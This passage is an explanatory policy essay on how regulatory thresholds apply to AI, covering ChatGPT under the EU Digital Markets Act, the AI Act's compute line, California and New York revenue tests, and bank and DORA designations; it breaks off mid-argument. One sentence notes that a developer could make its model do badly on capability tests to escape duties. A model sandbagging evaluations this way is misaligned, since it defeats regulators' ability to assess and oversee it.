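Every six months, OpenAI has to publish how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Land reported the first two figures below, and Search Engine Journal reported the 159.1 million users that OpenAI had declared when the Commission designated the service.

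| Period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| Previous report, 2024 | 11.2 million |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| April to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| April to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI says it calculates this number only for the DSA and warns against using it for other purposes. The DMA has its own counting method, but the difference is unlikely to matter for the end-user threshold. Even if only a quarter of the people in the latest figure counted under the DMA, ChatGPT would still have more than 46 million end users.

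Assuming that OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year, ChatGPT's search function was clearly below the end-user threshold in 2024 and above it in 2025. Its 120.4 million users from April to September 2025 would average 60 million over the full year even if nobody had used it in the other six months. The same calculation gives almost 93 million for 2026. If 2027 is similar, ChatGPT will have met the threshold for three years on 31 December 2027.

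The presumption could therefore first apply on 1 January 2028. OpenAI would have until 1 March to notify the Commission, which would decide by about mid-May. The DMA's duties would begin around mid-November 2028, almost six years after ChatGPT's launch. By then, the DSA's stricter duties would have applied to ChatGPT for 22 months.

The other thresholds are easier to check, apart from the one for business users. OpenAI meets the market-value threshold of €75 billion, since a share sale in October 2025 valued the company at about $500 billion. While its value stays above that threshold, its EU turnover does not matter. OpenAI also meets the requirement to offer the service in at least three member states, because ChatGPT's 185.6 million EU users outnumber the people of Germany and France, the two most populous, which have about 152 million inhabitants combined.

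### Who is a business user of a chatbot?

A bakery in Lyon might have a website that ChatGPT links to when someone asks where to buy bread nearby. The bakery might also pay for ChatGPT and use it to write its menus, and later hire a programmer to build an ordering app that works inside ChatGPT.

If ChatGPT is a search engine, the bakery counts as a business user as long as its website is in the search engine's index. If ChatGPT is a virtual assistant, the bakery counts only because of its app. In either case, the bakery is not reaching customers through ChatGPT when it pays to make menus with it, so in that role it is an end user, like a student who asks for help with an essay.

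If ChatGPT counted as a search engine, it would almost certainly have the 10,000 business users it needs, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses. OpenAI would probably fail if it argued that the websites belong to a partner's index rather than its own. PPC Land reports that most of Google's challengers, including chatbots, depend at least partly on "syndication", where they send queries to a larger partner and show that partner's results. But even a modest index of OpenAI's own would contain 10,000 European businesses.

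The figure for a virtual assistant is much less certain. OpenAI's DSA page does not give the number of EU developers who offer apps in ChatGPT or of people who use it without searching. If the whole service already had 45 million EU users in 2024, and 10,000 EU developers offered apps for it in each year from 2024 to 2026, the presumption could apply a year earlier, on 1 January 2027. The developer condition looks difficult to meet for 2024.

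| Condition | ChatGPT as a search engine | ChatGPT as a virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | Met | Met |
| Three member states | Met | Almost certainly met |
| 45 million end users | Met in 2025, very likely in 2026 | Very likely met in both years, unclear for 2024 |
| 10,000 business users | Very likely met | Unclear |
| Earliest date for the presumption | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027, but unlikely |

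A few weeks before the DSA designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to place advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note. The DMA covers the advertising business of any company that also offers another core platform service, such as a search engine. If ChatGPT contains a search engine, OpenAI's advertising could become a core platform service too, and the advertisers would count as its business users.

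The Commission could also use its own judgement to designate OpenAI before the three years are over, or treat it as an emerging gatekeeper with lighter duties. This would now save little time. An investigation that opened in January 2027 and met its twelve-month target would end in January 2028, about four months before the Commission would have to decide under the presumption.

### How OpenAI might contest a designation

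If ChatGPT met the thresholds as a search engine, OpenAI's best argument against designation would probably be that ChatGPT is small next to Google Search. The same argument worked for Bing. According to the July decision, Google still has around 90 per cent of searches worldwide and Bing around 5 per cent. OpenAI could argue that businesses that want people to find them online still depend mainly on Google.

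This argument would be weaker for ChatGPT than it was for Bing. ChatGPT's search function grew more than fourfold between its reports for March 2025 and September 2026. Its users may also get a complete answer without opening any website, so they may never see a business that ChatGPT leaves out, whereas a page of links could still show it lower down. The Commission could use this as evidence that ChatGPT is a distinct kind of gateway, but it would need to know how many purchases and visits begin there.

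If the Commission instead classed ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, as Alphabet prefers, it would compare ChatGPT's scale with that of other assistants, among which ChatGPT is one of the largest. This would make a rebuttal harder for OpenAI, so the choice of category could decide whether the rebuttal succeeds.

Reaching the thresholds could also make Google's search data more expensive for OpenAI, even before any designation. ChatGPT may be entitled to buy that data from January 2027. The European Commission allows Google to charge more than the usual cost-based price in exceptional circumstances, for example when the buyer's search engine is large enough to meet the gatekeeper thresholds. After designation, OpenAI would have to share its own search data with other search engines, and it could still be buying Google's under the same duty.

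### Why AI agents do not count as users

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as comparing hotels and booking one. The DMA defines end users and business users only as natural or legal persons, meaning people and organisations such as companies. An AI agent is neither, so it does not count as a user, and a company that runs a thousand agents on an assistant counts as one user.

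The number of agents would be easy to manipulate and a poor measure of how many people depend on the service, because a company can start thousands of agents in an afternoon and shut them down again.

Leaving agents out still causes a problem because they change how businesses reach customers. Suppose that 20 million people, most of whom already use an assistant every month for other things, stop visiting hotel websites and ask it to book their rooms instead. The assistant now determines which hotels they consider, but its user figures may hardly change. The hotels count as its business users only if they have built apps for it or, if it is a search engine, have websites in its index. The assistant's influence over the hotel trade could therefore grow greatly without bringing it closer to a threshold.

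AI agents may also make the user counts of the websites they visit less reliable. If an agent logs in with its owner's account, the website may count the owner as an active user. If the agent compares prices without logging in, the website may count it as an unknown visitor or filter it out as a bot.

The July decision on search data raises a similar problem. Google must remove "invalid traffic" from the data, which PPC Land reports includes queries and clicks made by machines or by people with no real interest in the results. When an agent searches for a hotel, the queries come from a machine, but its owner really wants a room. If Google removes all such queries, its competitors will learn less about what people want as agents do more of the searching.

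AI agents could also weaken some existing gatekeepers. A shopper who visits Amazon out of habit may never see a cheaper offer elsewhere, but an agent can quickly check twenty shops. A seller would then depend less on Amazon's ranking and more on how the agent's developer has trained it to choose. Agents can only do this if gatekeepers give them access, which is why the Android decision and the WhatsApp case matter for assistants from independent companies. Agents would improve competition much more if people could choose among several than if one handled most purchases.

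The Commission can consider this kind of influence when it designates by judgement, because the number of users is only one of the seven elements. The share of bookings or purchases made through an assistant would measure its importance better than the number of people who opened it, but the assistant's developer would hold most of the data.

### Should generative AI be on the list?

Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and her co-authors argued in 2023 that generative AI should become a core platform service. Their main reason was that a generative AI company that offered no other listed service could not otherwise become a gatekeeper, whatever its size, so OpenAI would remain outside the DMA. They also argued that a gatekeeper that controls a family of connected products can carry its advantages from one market to another, and that people find it hard to switch once their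 data and projects are spread across those products.

Their third point concerns Article 5(8), which prohibits a gatekeeper from requiring people to sign up for one core platform service in order to use another. As they read it, the ban does not stop a gatekeeper from requiring people to sign up for its AI assistant as long as generative AI is not on the list of core platform services.

The legal scholar Alba Ribera Martínez disagrees, Kirkwood reports. She regards generative AI mostly as a feature inside services that the Commission has already designated. She would prefer the Commission to enforce the existing duties on those services and use existing categories such as cloud computing and virtual assistants. She argues that most of the duties do not fit a standalone AI service. The duty to get consent before combining personal data would come too late, because the developer would have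 combined the data to train its model before designation. She also thinks developers might withhold features from Europeans or have other companies develop their models.

Her objection about timing is only partly convincing, because a developer that trains a new model every few months would have to follow the rule for the next one, even if it did not have to undo the last. The risk that companies will withhold features is more serious, but it applies to any strict rule for AI services and is not a specific reason to keep generative AI off the list.

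The argument made by Yaşar and her co-authors is now somewhat weaker for a different reason. When ChatGPT launched, it could not search the web, and OpenAI had no obvious place in the DMA. ChatGPT can now search the web, and the Commission treats that function as a search engine, so the DMA can cover OpenAI without any change to its list of core platform services.

A gap remains for companies that sell other businesses access to an AI model. Such a company's model might be built into thousands of other companies' products and influence the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive, even if the company runs no search engine or assistant itself. Those people would be customers of the other companies and not end users of the model provider, much as a bank's customers are not end users of AWS. Adding chatbots to the list would close this gap only if the new category also covered the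 models behind them.

### What the 2026 review concluded about AI

The Commission asked for opinions on AI as part of its first review of the DMA, in a separate consultation that opened on 27 August 2025 and closed four weeks later. Respondents raised concerns about interoperability, about gatekeepers who favour their own AI products, and about access to data and cloud services. The European Commission sorted their opinions into three groups:

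- Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the current rules. They thought the DMA could deal with most problems if the Commission opened up operating systems and search data and designated the large cloud services.
- A large number wanted to change the DMA. Some proposed a new category for AI models and chatbots, or a definition of search engines that explicitly included AI services. Others wanted gatekeepers to share model parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training, or people's chat histories.
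- A smaller number, including gatekeepers and organisations affiliated with them, advised caution. They said that AI companies compete strongly, that AI does not have the structural problems of other digital services, and that action would be premature.

The first group has had the most success so far. Within eight months of the review, the Commission had adopted the decisions on Android and search data and designated AWS and Azure. The review also mentions a smaller change, which the Commission obtained without a formal decision. Microsoft sells keyboards with a key for its assistant, Copilot, and people can now set that key to open another company's assistant.

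The Commission did not fully accept the third group's view. It called AI a maturing technology that could become "the most powerful general-purpose technology yet" and said this justified special vigilance. It also noted that several layers of the AI industry share features with other digital markets, such as economies of scale, network effects and companies that own several stages of production. The gatekeepers in the third group had an interest in the opposite conclusion, but their evidence of strong competition may still be right.

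The Commission postponed its decision on the list of core platform services. It promised to prioritise assessing what it could learn from its current investigations. This includes keeping under review whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, and whether it needs an Article 19 investigation to add AI services or update the duties. No company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds, although some respondents wanted it to designate Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant.

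Waiting is a reasonable choice for ChatGPT, because the search-engine category already covers part of it and the presumption may apply in 2028. Waiting is riskier for AI models and for assistants that do not search the web, because an amendment would take years and the Commission has not started the investigation that comes first.

### How lasting is an assistant's position?

The DMA presumes that a service is entrenched after three years of high user numbers. ChatGPT's search function almost tripled its EU users between the periods ending in March and September 2025, in a market that Google had long dominated. This growth could suggest that ChatGPT is not entrenched, because another newcomer might challenge it in the same way. ByteDance made a similar argument for TikTok, and the General Court answered that a challenger can quickly consolidate its own position. By that reasoning, the same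 growth could suggest that ChatGPT is becoming entrenched.

Growth has slowed since then, to 32 per cent in the next half-year and 17 per cent in the following one. ChatGPT may already reach nearly all the Europeans who want such a service, or newcomers may be choosing its competitors. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they do not show how many people also use Gemini or another assistant.

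To prove that people use several assistants, OpenAI would need better data than the single-country figure Meta offered for Messenger. The tasks people use each assistant for would also matter. Someone who asks Gemini about the weather and lets ChatGPT manage a small business depends on ChatGPT, even if they have as many conversations with Gemini.

The difficulty of switching varies just as much. A person who asks occasional questions can change assistants in a minute and lose almost nothing. Switching is harder for someone whose assistant has stored two years of conversations and details of their projects, and has access to their email and calendar. The respondents who asked for a right to transfer chat histories were presumably thinking of such people. A developer who has built an app for ChatGPT would also have to adapt it for another assistant and find its customers again.

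Model quality is a less stable advantage, because developers release new models every few months and OpenAI's is not always the best. ChatGPT's EU search figure still rose in every report, so its users did not leave in large numbers whenever a competitor had a better model. This suggests that habit and familiarity do more than technical quality to keep people using an assistant. The evidence is weak, because the whole market was growing and ChatGPT could have gained users while losing market share.

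Google's position in AI assistants may be more durable than OpenAI's. According to the July decision, Alphabet's chatbots are better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant at finding web content because they benefit from data collected by Google Search. The Commission ordered Google to share that data, partly to keep its advantage in search from extending to chatbots. Google also controls Android, where other companies' assistants will have restricted access until at least the summer of 2027. OpenAI has no phone operating system or browser of comparable reach, so it depends more on people choosing to open ChatGPT.

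The presumption could still apply to OpenAI, because the thresholds do not depend on a service's lead over its competitors. ChatGPT could lose three-quarters of its EU search users in 2027, most of them to Gemini, and still have more than 45 million.

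## Tests that count computing power, revenue or systemic importance

The DMA counts users and money because those figures help show whether a market is open to rivals. Other laws use structural thresholds to address severe or systemic risk, and they too take effect before anyone has proved misconduct. The EU's AI Act counts the computing power used to train a model. California and New York count both computing power and the developer's revenue. Financial regulators look at how much the rest of the system depends on a bank or one of its suppliers.

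### The AI Act's line at 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

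According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

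A developer can estimate this number in two ways, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out. One uses the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training process corrects the parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the simple formula is accurate enough for a model this far above the threshold.

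The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they reach. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would cross the AI Act's threshold after about 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, which the AI company xAI had in 2024, would cross it in about three days.

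### The procedure beside the DMA's

*Article 52* (European Commission) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this strictly. Because training on this scale takes planning, providers should estimate the total computing power before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

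Erben and colleagues compared six points at which a provider might notify the regulator. Three to twelve months before training, when the provider plans its data centres, its estimate of the computing power needed is still very uncertain. When training ends, the figure is exact, but it is too late to prevent anything. The researchers prefer the last days or weeks before training, when the provider has committed its chips but hasn't yet spent most of the computing time. Even then, the regulator learns little about the model's dangers because the model does not exist yet.

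The provider can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, wording close to the DMA's. The European Commission then considers whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question, as it does for a company contesting gatekeeper designation. The provider carries the burden of proof and should send evidence about the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores.

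A provider cannot rely on its safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risks. The Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses such risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible because safeguards can fail, and one purpose of the duties is to check them. The DMA similarly excludes the argument that a gatekeeper's conduct makes its products better. Both laws require the company to show that it lacks the position or capability in question, rather than that it behaves well.

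Under the AI Act, a provider's duties apply from the time its model meets the condition, including while the Commission considers a rebuttal. They continue if the Commission rejects the provider's arguments and end when it informs the provider that it accepts them. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

| Step | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
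|---|---|---|
| What the law classifies | A company, for a listed service | A model |
| Main figures | Users, with turnover or market value | More than 10²⁵ training operations |
| How long they must hold | Three financial years for users | No waiting period |
| Time to notify | Two months after meeting the thresholds | Two weeks after meeting the line or knowing that the model will |
| Duties during a rebuttal | Not yet in force | In force |
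| Designation below the figures | Investigation of the three gatekeeper requirements | Overall assessment of a list of criteria |
| Who can change the figures | Parliament and Council, by a new law | The Commission, by a delegated act |

A delegated act is a secondary rule that the Commission adopts itself, although the Parliament or the Council can object. The AI Act therefore has a much quicker way to correct a badly set threshold than the DMA does.

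According to the European Commission, the definition of high-impact capabilities also shifts automatically as the most advanced models improve. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, when few models were better. A new model of the same strength would be far behind the leaders today, and its developer could reasonably argue that it no longer belongs in the class. But a model stays just as useful to an attacker when competitors build better ones, and it becomes less dangerous only if people have also improved their defences, which comparing models with each other does not measure.

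Providers in the class must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

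The Act is less clear about models that stay inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may still cover a model they never release to the public. The DMA does not cover models still in the laboratory, because a service without users cannot meet its tests.

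### Designation, and another 10,000 business users

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It makes an overall assessment using the criteria in Annex XIII. The examples in the European Commission's *Recital 111* are the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that drive AI agents. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

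One criterion in Annex XIII looks as if it came from the DMA. The Commission must consider whether a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, and the Act presumes this once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number is the same as in the DMA, but it does a different job:

- Under the DMA the businesses must use the service during the year, whereas the AI Act only requires them to be registered.
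- The DMA also requires 45 million end users. Annex XIII mentions registered end users without giving a number.
- The DMA's figure is only one of the conditions for its presumption. The AI Act's figure creates a presumption about one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the others.

This criterion partly fills a gap in the DMA, which does not cover a company that only sells other businesses access to its model. Under Annex XIII, those customers count. If 12,000 European companies have registered to use a model, the Commission has a reason to look at it even if it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is well below the compute threshold.

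Reach alone may not be enough for designation under the AI Act. Article 51's reference to equivalent capabilities "or an impact" suggests that it might be, but the Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular but mediocre model would have a good argument against designation.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined how a regulator could use this criterion. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Their main worry is bias. If a chatbot frames political questions slightly in one direction, the effect on each person may be tiny but could add up across millions of users, even if the model is not very capable.

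They proposed that whoever offers a model to users should report each model's monthly number of users, and that the authority should add the reports together. Counting only the developer's own customers would often give far too low a figure, because one customer may run an app with a million users. Under the proposal, the app's operator would report those users too. They expect the double counting of some people to matter little. They also suggested that reach should matter only when a model has millions of users, a much higher threshold than 10,000 registered businesses.

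Röttger and colleagues think the risks from reach are almost certainly occurring already, but are less severe than those from advanced capabilities, since "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". That seems right for chatbots' influence on political opinion. However, they deliberately left out models used in critical services such as power grids, hospitals and banks. A model with 40 customers could have considerable risk-relevant power if all of them were grid operators, but neither their measure nor the DMA's threshold of 10,000 business users would capture it.

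### How many models are over the line

Nobody has a complete count of the models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, because many developers do not publish their training figures. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates reached this threshold, sometimes inferring the figure from benchmark results. The number has probably grown since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

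*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a total of between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Estimates by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to more than 2,000, too wide a range to help a regulator decide how many staff to hire.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. They thought a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If so, the higher threshold would cover more models than Erben and colleagues wanted by 2027, and would soon need raising again. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between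 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the threshold would have to rise tenfold about every year and a half to keep up.

Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

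### Is training compute still a good measure?

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the AI Act's compute thresholds as one-dimensional. It sees them as a departure from the Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and based on how an AI system was used. Lawmakers added the thresholds during the negotiations, after large models such as those behind ChatGPT appeared.

Compute thresholds also face technical objections. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing, so a model below the threshold today may be stronger than one above it two years ago. Much of the recent improvement also comes after the main training run. Erben and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on this later training, and add that they would not have predicted the shift a year earlier. Reasoning models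 also perform better when they spend more time on each answer, but a count of training operations excludes the computing done during use.

The total is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or combine ten models that each took 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest of the ten, mainly because this is practical. They admit that a developer could exploit the rule to hide computing, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. The Marketplace case under the DMA suggests that regulators should expect companies to notice this loophole.

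They defend compute on the ground that other measures are worse for early warning. A developer can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it against the number of chips and the length of the run without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost closely, so the threshold spares small companies. A regulator could compare both ways of calculating compute, protect whistleblowers, and look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared training. The threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate models that fall below it.

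This defence is convincing for a first filter, but it is much weaker if nobody uses the power to designate, because cheap and efficient models would then escape the threshold. Compute also doesn't measure how a model is deployed or who depends on it, and Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship between capability and risk is poorly understood.

The alternative is to test capabilities directly. A proposal in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would combine the results of many existing benchmarks into one or a few scores to identify the most capable models. This comes closer to measuring what the Act targets. But it requires a finished model, or at least a good forecast of its capabilities, and a developer wanting to avoid the duties would have a reason to make its model do badly on the tests.

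Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing-power threshold, so that it keeps catching the same capabilities, while limited staff and better defences in society are reasons to raise it. The Commission cannot choose sensibly between the two until it decides whether it wants to watch the few models at the frontier or every model that can do a certain kind of harm. The second aim seems more relevant to severe risk, but it would cover more models each year.

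### Revenue lines in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets one threshold for the computing power used to train a model and another for the developer's revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

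All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk by reference to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the duties cover systems that have not been released to customers.

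New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and adopted its $500 million revenue threshold. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the EU's AI Act.

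The revenue threshold protects start-ups and universities from paperwork they cannot afford, which is a clear advantage for a legislature. But revenue is a poor sign of danger because it measures what customers have paid. A laboratory that has raised $10 billion from investors and sells nothing may have a more dangerous model than a company with a popular chatbot. New York's earlier test would have covered that laboratory if it had spent enough on computing. The DMA's test would at least include its market value.

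This false negative does limited damage in California, because the laboratory would still have the duties that apply to every frontier developer. But it would not have to publish a framework or report on internal use, and a company without customers would create most of its risk through internal use.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed making the developer the main target of regulation. A company would come under the rules because of its overall characteristics and activities, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, even if none of its models crossed a threshold.

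They base part of their case on the same weaknesses of training compute that Erben and colleagues describe. A company is also easier to identify than a model, because it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins when the company updates its systems every few weeks.

They also argue that many dangers are not tied to any one model. A company may store its most valuable models on poorly protected servers, give its staff no safe way to report problems, or let unreleased systems run much of its research. A regulator that examines finished models one at a time could miss all of these problems, while a regulator that supervises the developer could review its security and internal controls together.

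The proposal fits companies whose risk comes from the scale of their research. It fits less well when a small group can cheaply copy or adapt a powerful model, because the group's spending may never approach the threshold. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, supervising that developer does little about what others do with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would therefore need another rule for dangerous models outside the largest companies. Spending could also be hard to verify in a large company, where the same engineers may work on advertising and on frontier models.

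SB 53 is already a compromise between the two approaches. A model must first cross the compute threshold, but the framework and reports then cover the developer's practices more broadly.

### Banks that the system cannot do without

Financial regulators have designated companies for systemic risk since the 2008 crisis, when governments rescued banks whose collapse might have brought down others. Each year the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes a list of global systemically important banks. It chooses the banks using a method from the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision.

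The method scores each bank on 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial companies, complexity, cross-border activity and substitutability. For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). A bank with 2 per cent of the sample's total exposures scores 200 for size. A bank goes on the list if the average of its five category scores is at least 130.

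Substitutability concerns how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's work. The indicators are the assets it keeps safe for clients, the payments it processes, the shares and bonds it helps companies issue, and its trading volume. These are only proxies. A bank that processes a tenth of all payments may still be easy to replace if another bank could take on its customers within days.

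The Basel Committee capped the substitutability category at 500 points after finding that it affected some banks more than intended. The final score is the average of five category scores, so substitutability can add at most 100 points, which is below the 130 needed. A bank that handled a third of the sample's client assets and payments, but was tiny in every other respect, would score over 400 without the cap and only 100 with it. Supervisors can add such a bank by judgement, but the formula alone would miss it. The cap may make sense for setting capital requirements, but it would be a strange choice for a test of what society could not readily replace.

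Banks on the list must hold extra capital, from 1 to 3.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, and prepare for an orderly failure. The November 2025 list used data from the end of 2024, and its capital requirements apply from January 2027, two years after the date of the data. That delay is tolerable for banks because their size and business usually change gradually.

### MetLife and the American changes of course

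The United States relied more on judgement for companies that are not banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress or activities could threaten financial stability. The Council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

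MetLife sued, and a federal judge overturned its designation in March 2016. She found that the Council had ignored its own guidance, in which it had said it would assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. She also found that it had assumed large losses for MetLife's partners without properly estimating them, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government later dropped its appeal. GE Capital, AIG and Prudential also left the list, which was empty by the end of 2018.

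The Council was mainly concerned with how much damage MetLife's failure would do, but the judge held it to its promise to consider how likely that failure was. The case depended partly on this difference, and any structural test for risk has to settle whether likelihood matters. A designation is much harder to defend if the regulator must estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. A law that clearly makes potential damage sufficient avoids this problem, but it also covers companies that are very unlikely to fail.

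In 2019 the Council changed its guidance to deal first with risky activities across the market. It would designate a single company only as a last resort, after weighing costs against benefits and estimating how likely the company was to fall into distress. In 2023, under a different administration, it dropped these conditions and again treated designation as an equal alternative to regulating activities. Rules for an activity treat competitors alike and do not depend on finding the right company, but they can miss the danger that arises when one company combines many activities.

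Politics has also changed numerical thresholds. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which American banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion, when it collapsed in March 2023. The authorities still considered its failure a systemic risk and invoked an exception to protect all its depositors. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, but the case is a warning for anyone who wants to raise a compute threshold mainly to cover fewer models.

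### Technology suppliers on the EU's critical list

The EU also designates companies that supply technology to banks, insurers and other financial firms. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and whether they have real alternatives.

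The financial authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, the same day the Commission opened its DMA investigations into AWS and Azure. The list has 19 suppliers, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. The authorities listed Google Cloud more than a year before the DMA decisions that left it out, because they assessed how much the financial system depended on each supplier and did not need to show that the supplier was a gateway to consumers.

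They can do this because financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts and send them to the supervisors. The registers record who relies on which supplier and for what, which the DMA's user counts do not. A designated supplier gets a lead overseer that can demand documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes. The recommendations are not binding, but national supervisors can ultimately require banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is credible only if the banks can manage without the service, which is least likely for the suppliers that most deserve designation.

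### What the tests measure, how fast and to what end

| Test | What it counts | How quickly it reacts | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA presumption | Users, and turnover or market value | After three years of user figures | Duties to keep markets open |
| AI Act presumption | Training compute of a model | Before or during training | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Training compute, and the developer's revenue | Revenue from the previous year | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
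| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | The developer's research spending | Potentially every year | Supervision of the whole developer |
| Global bank list | Shares of 13 kinds of activity | About two years from data to capital rules | More capital and plans for failure |
| US designation of non-banks | Potential damage, by judgement | No fixed timetable | Federal Reserve supervision |
| DORA | Dependence of financial firms | From regular reports on contracts | Inspections and recommendations |

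The tests that can be applied earliest use the least direct evidence of dependence. Training compute is available before a model has any users, so it can be an early sign of capability, but it cannot show whether anyone will come to depend on the model. DORA's registers show dependence quite well, but only after firms have signed the contracts and moved their systems.

The consequences also differ in how much they would help if something went wrong. Extra capital lets a bank absorb losses, and plans for failure help others take over its work. The AI laws mostly require developers to assess and report risks, which may prevent an accident but does not give a hospital or grid operator a replacement system. The AI Act goes furthest, because the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. But restricting a model that thousands of companies already rely on would cause some of the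 disruption the Act is meant to prevent.

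## Position or conduct as evidence of dangerous power

The DMA's presumption, the compute thresholds and the bank list all let an authority act before anyone has done harm. A regulator could defend the same approach to severe AI risk with this argument:

1. Some AI systems and companies have risk-relevant power, or soon will.
2. Their harmful conduct may show itself only once it is too late to reverse.
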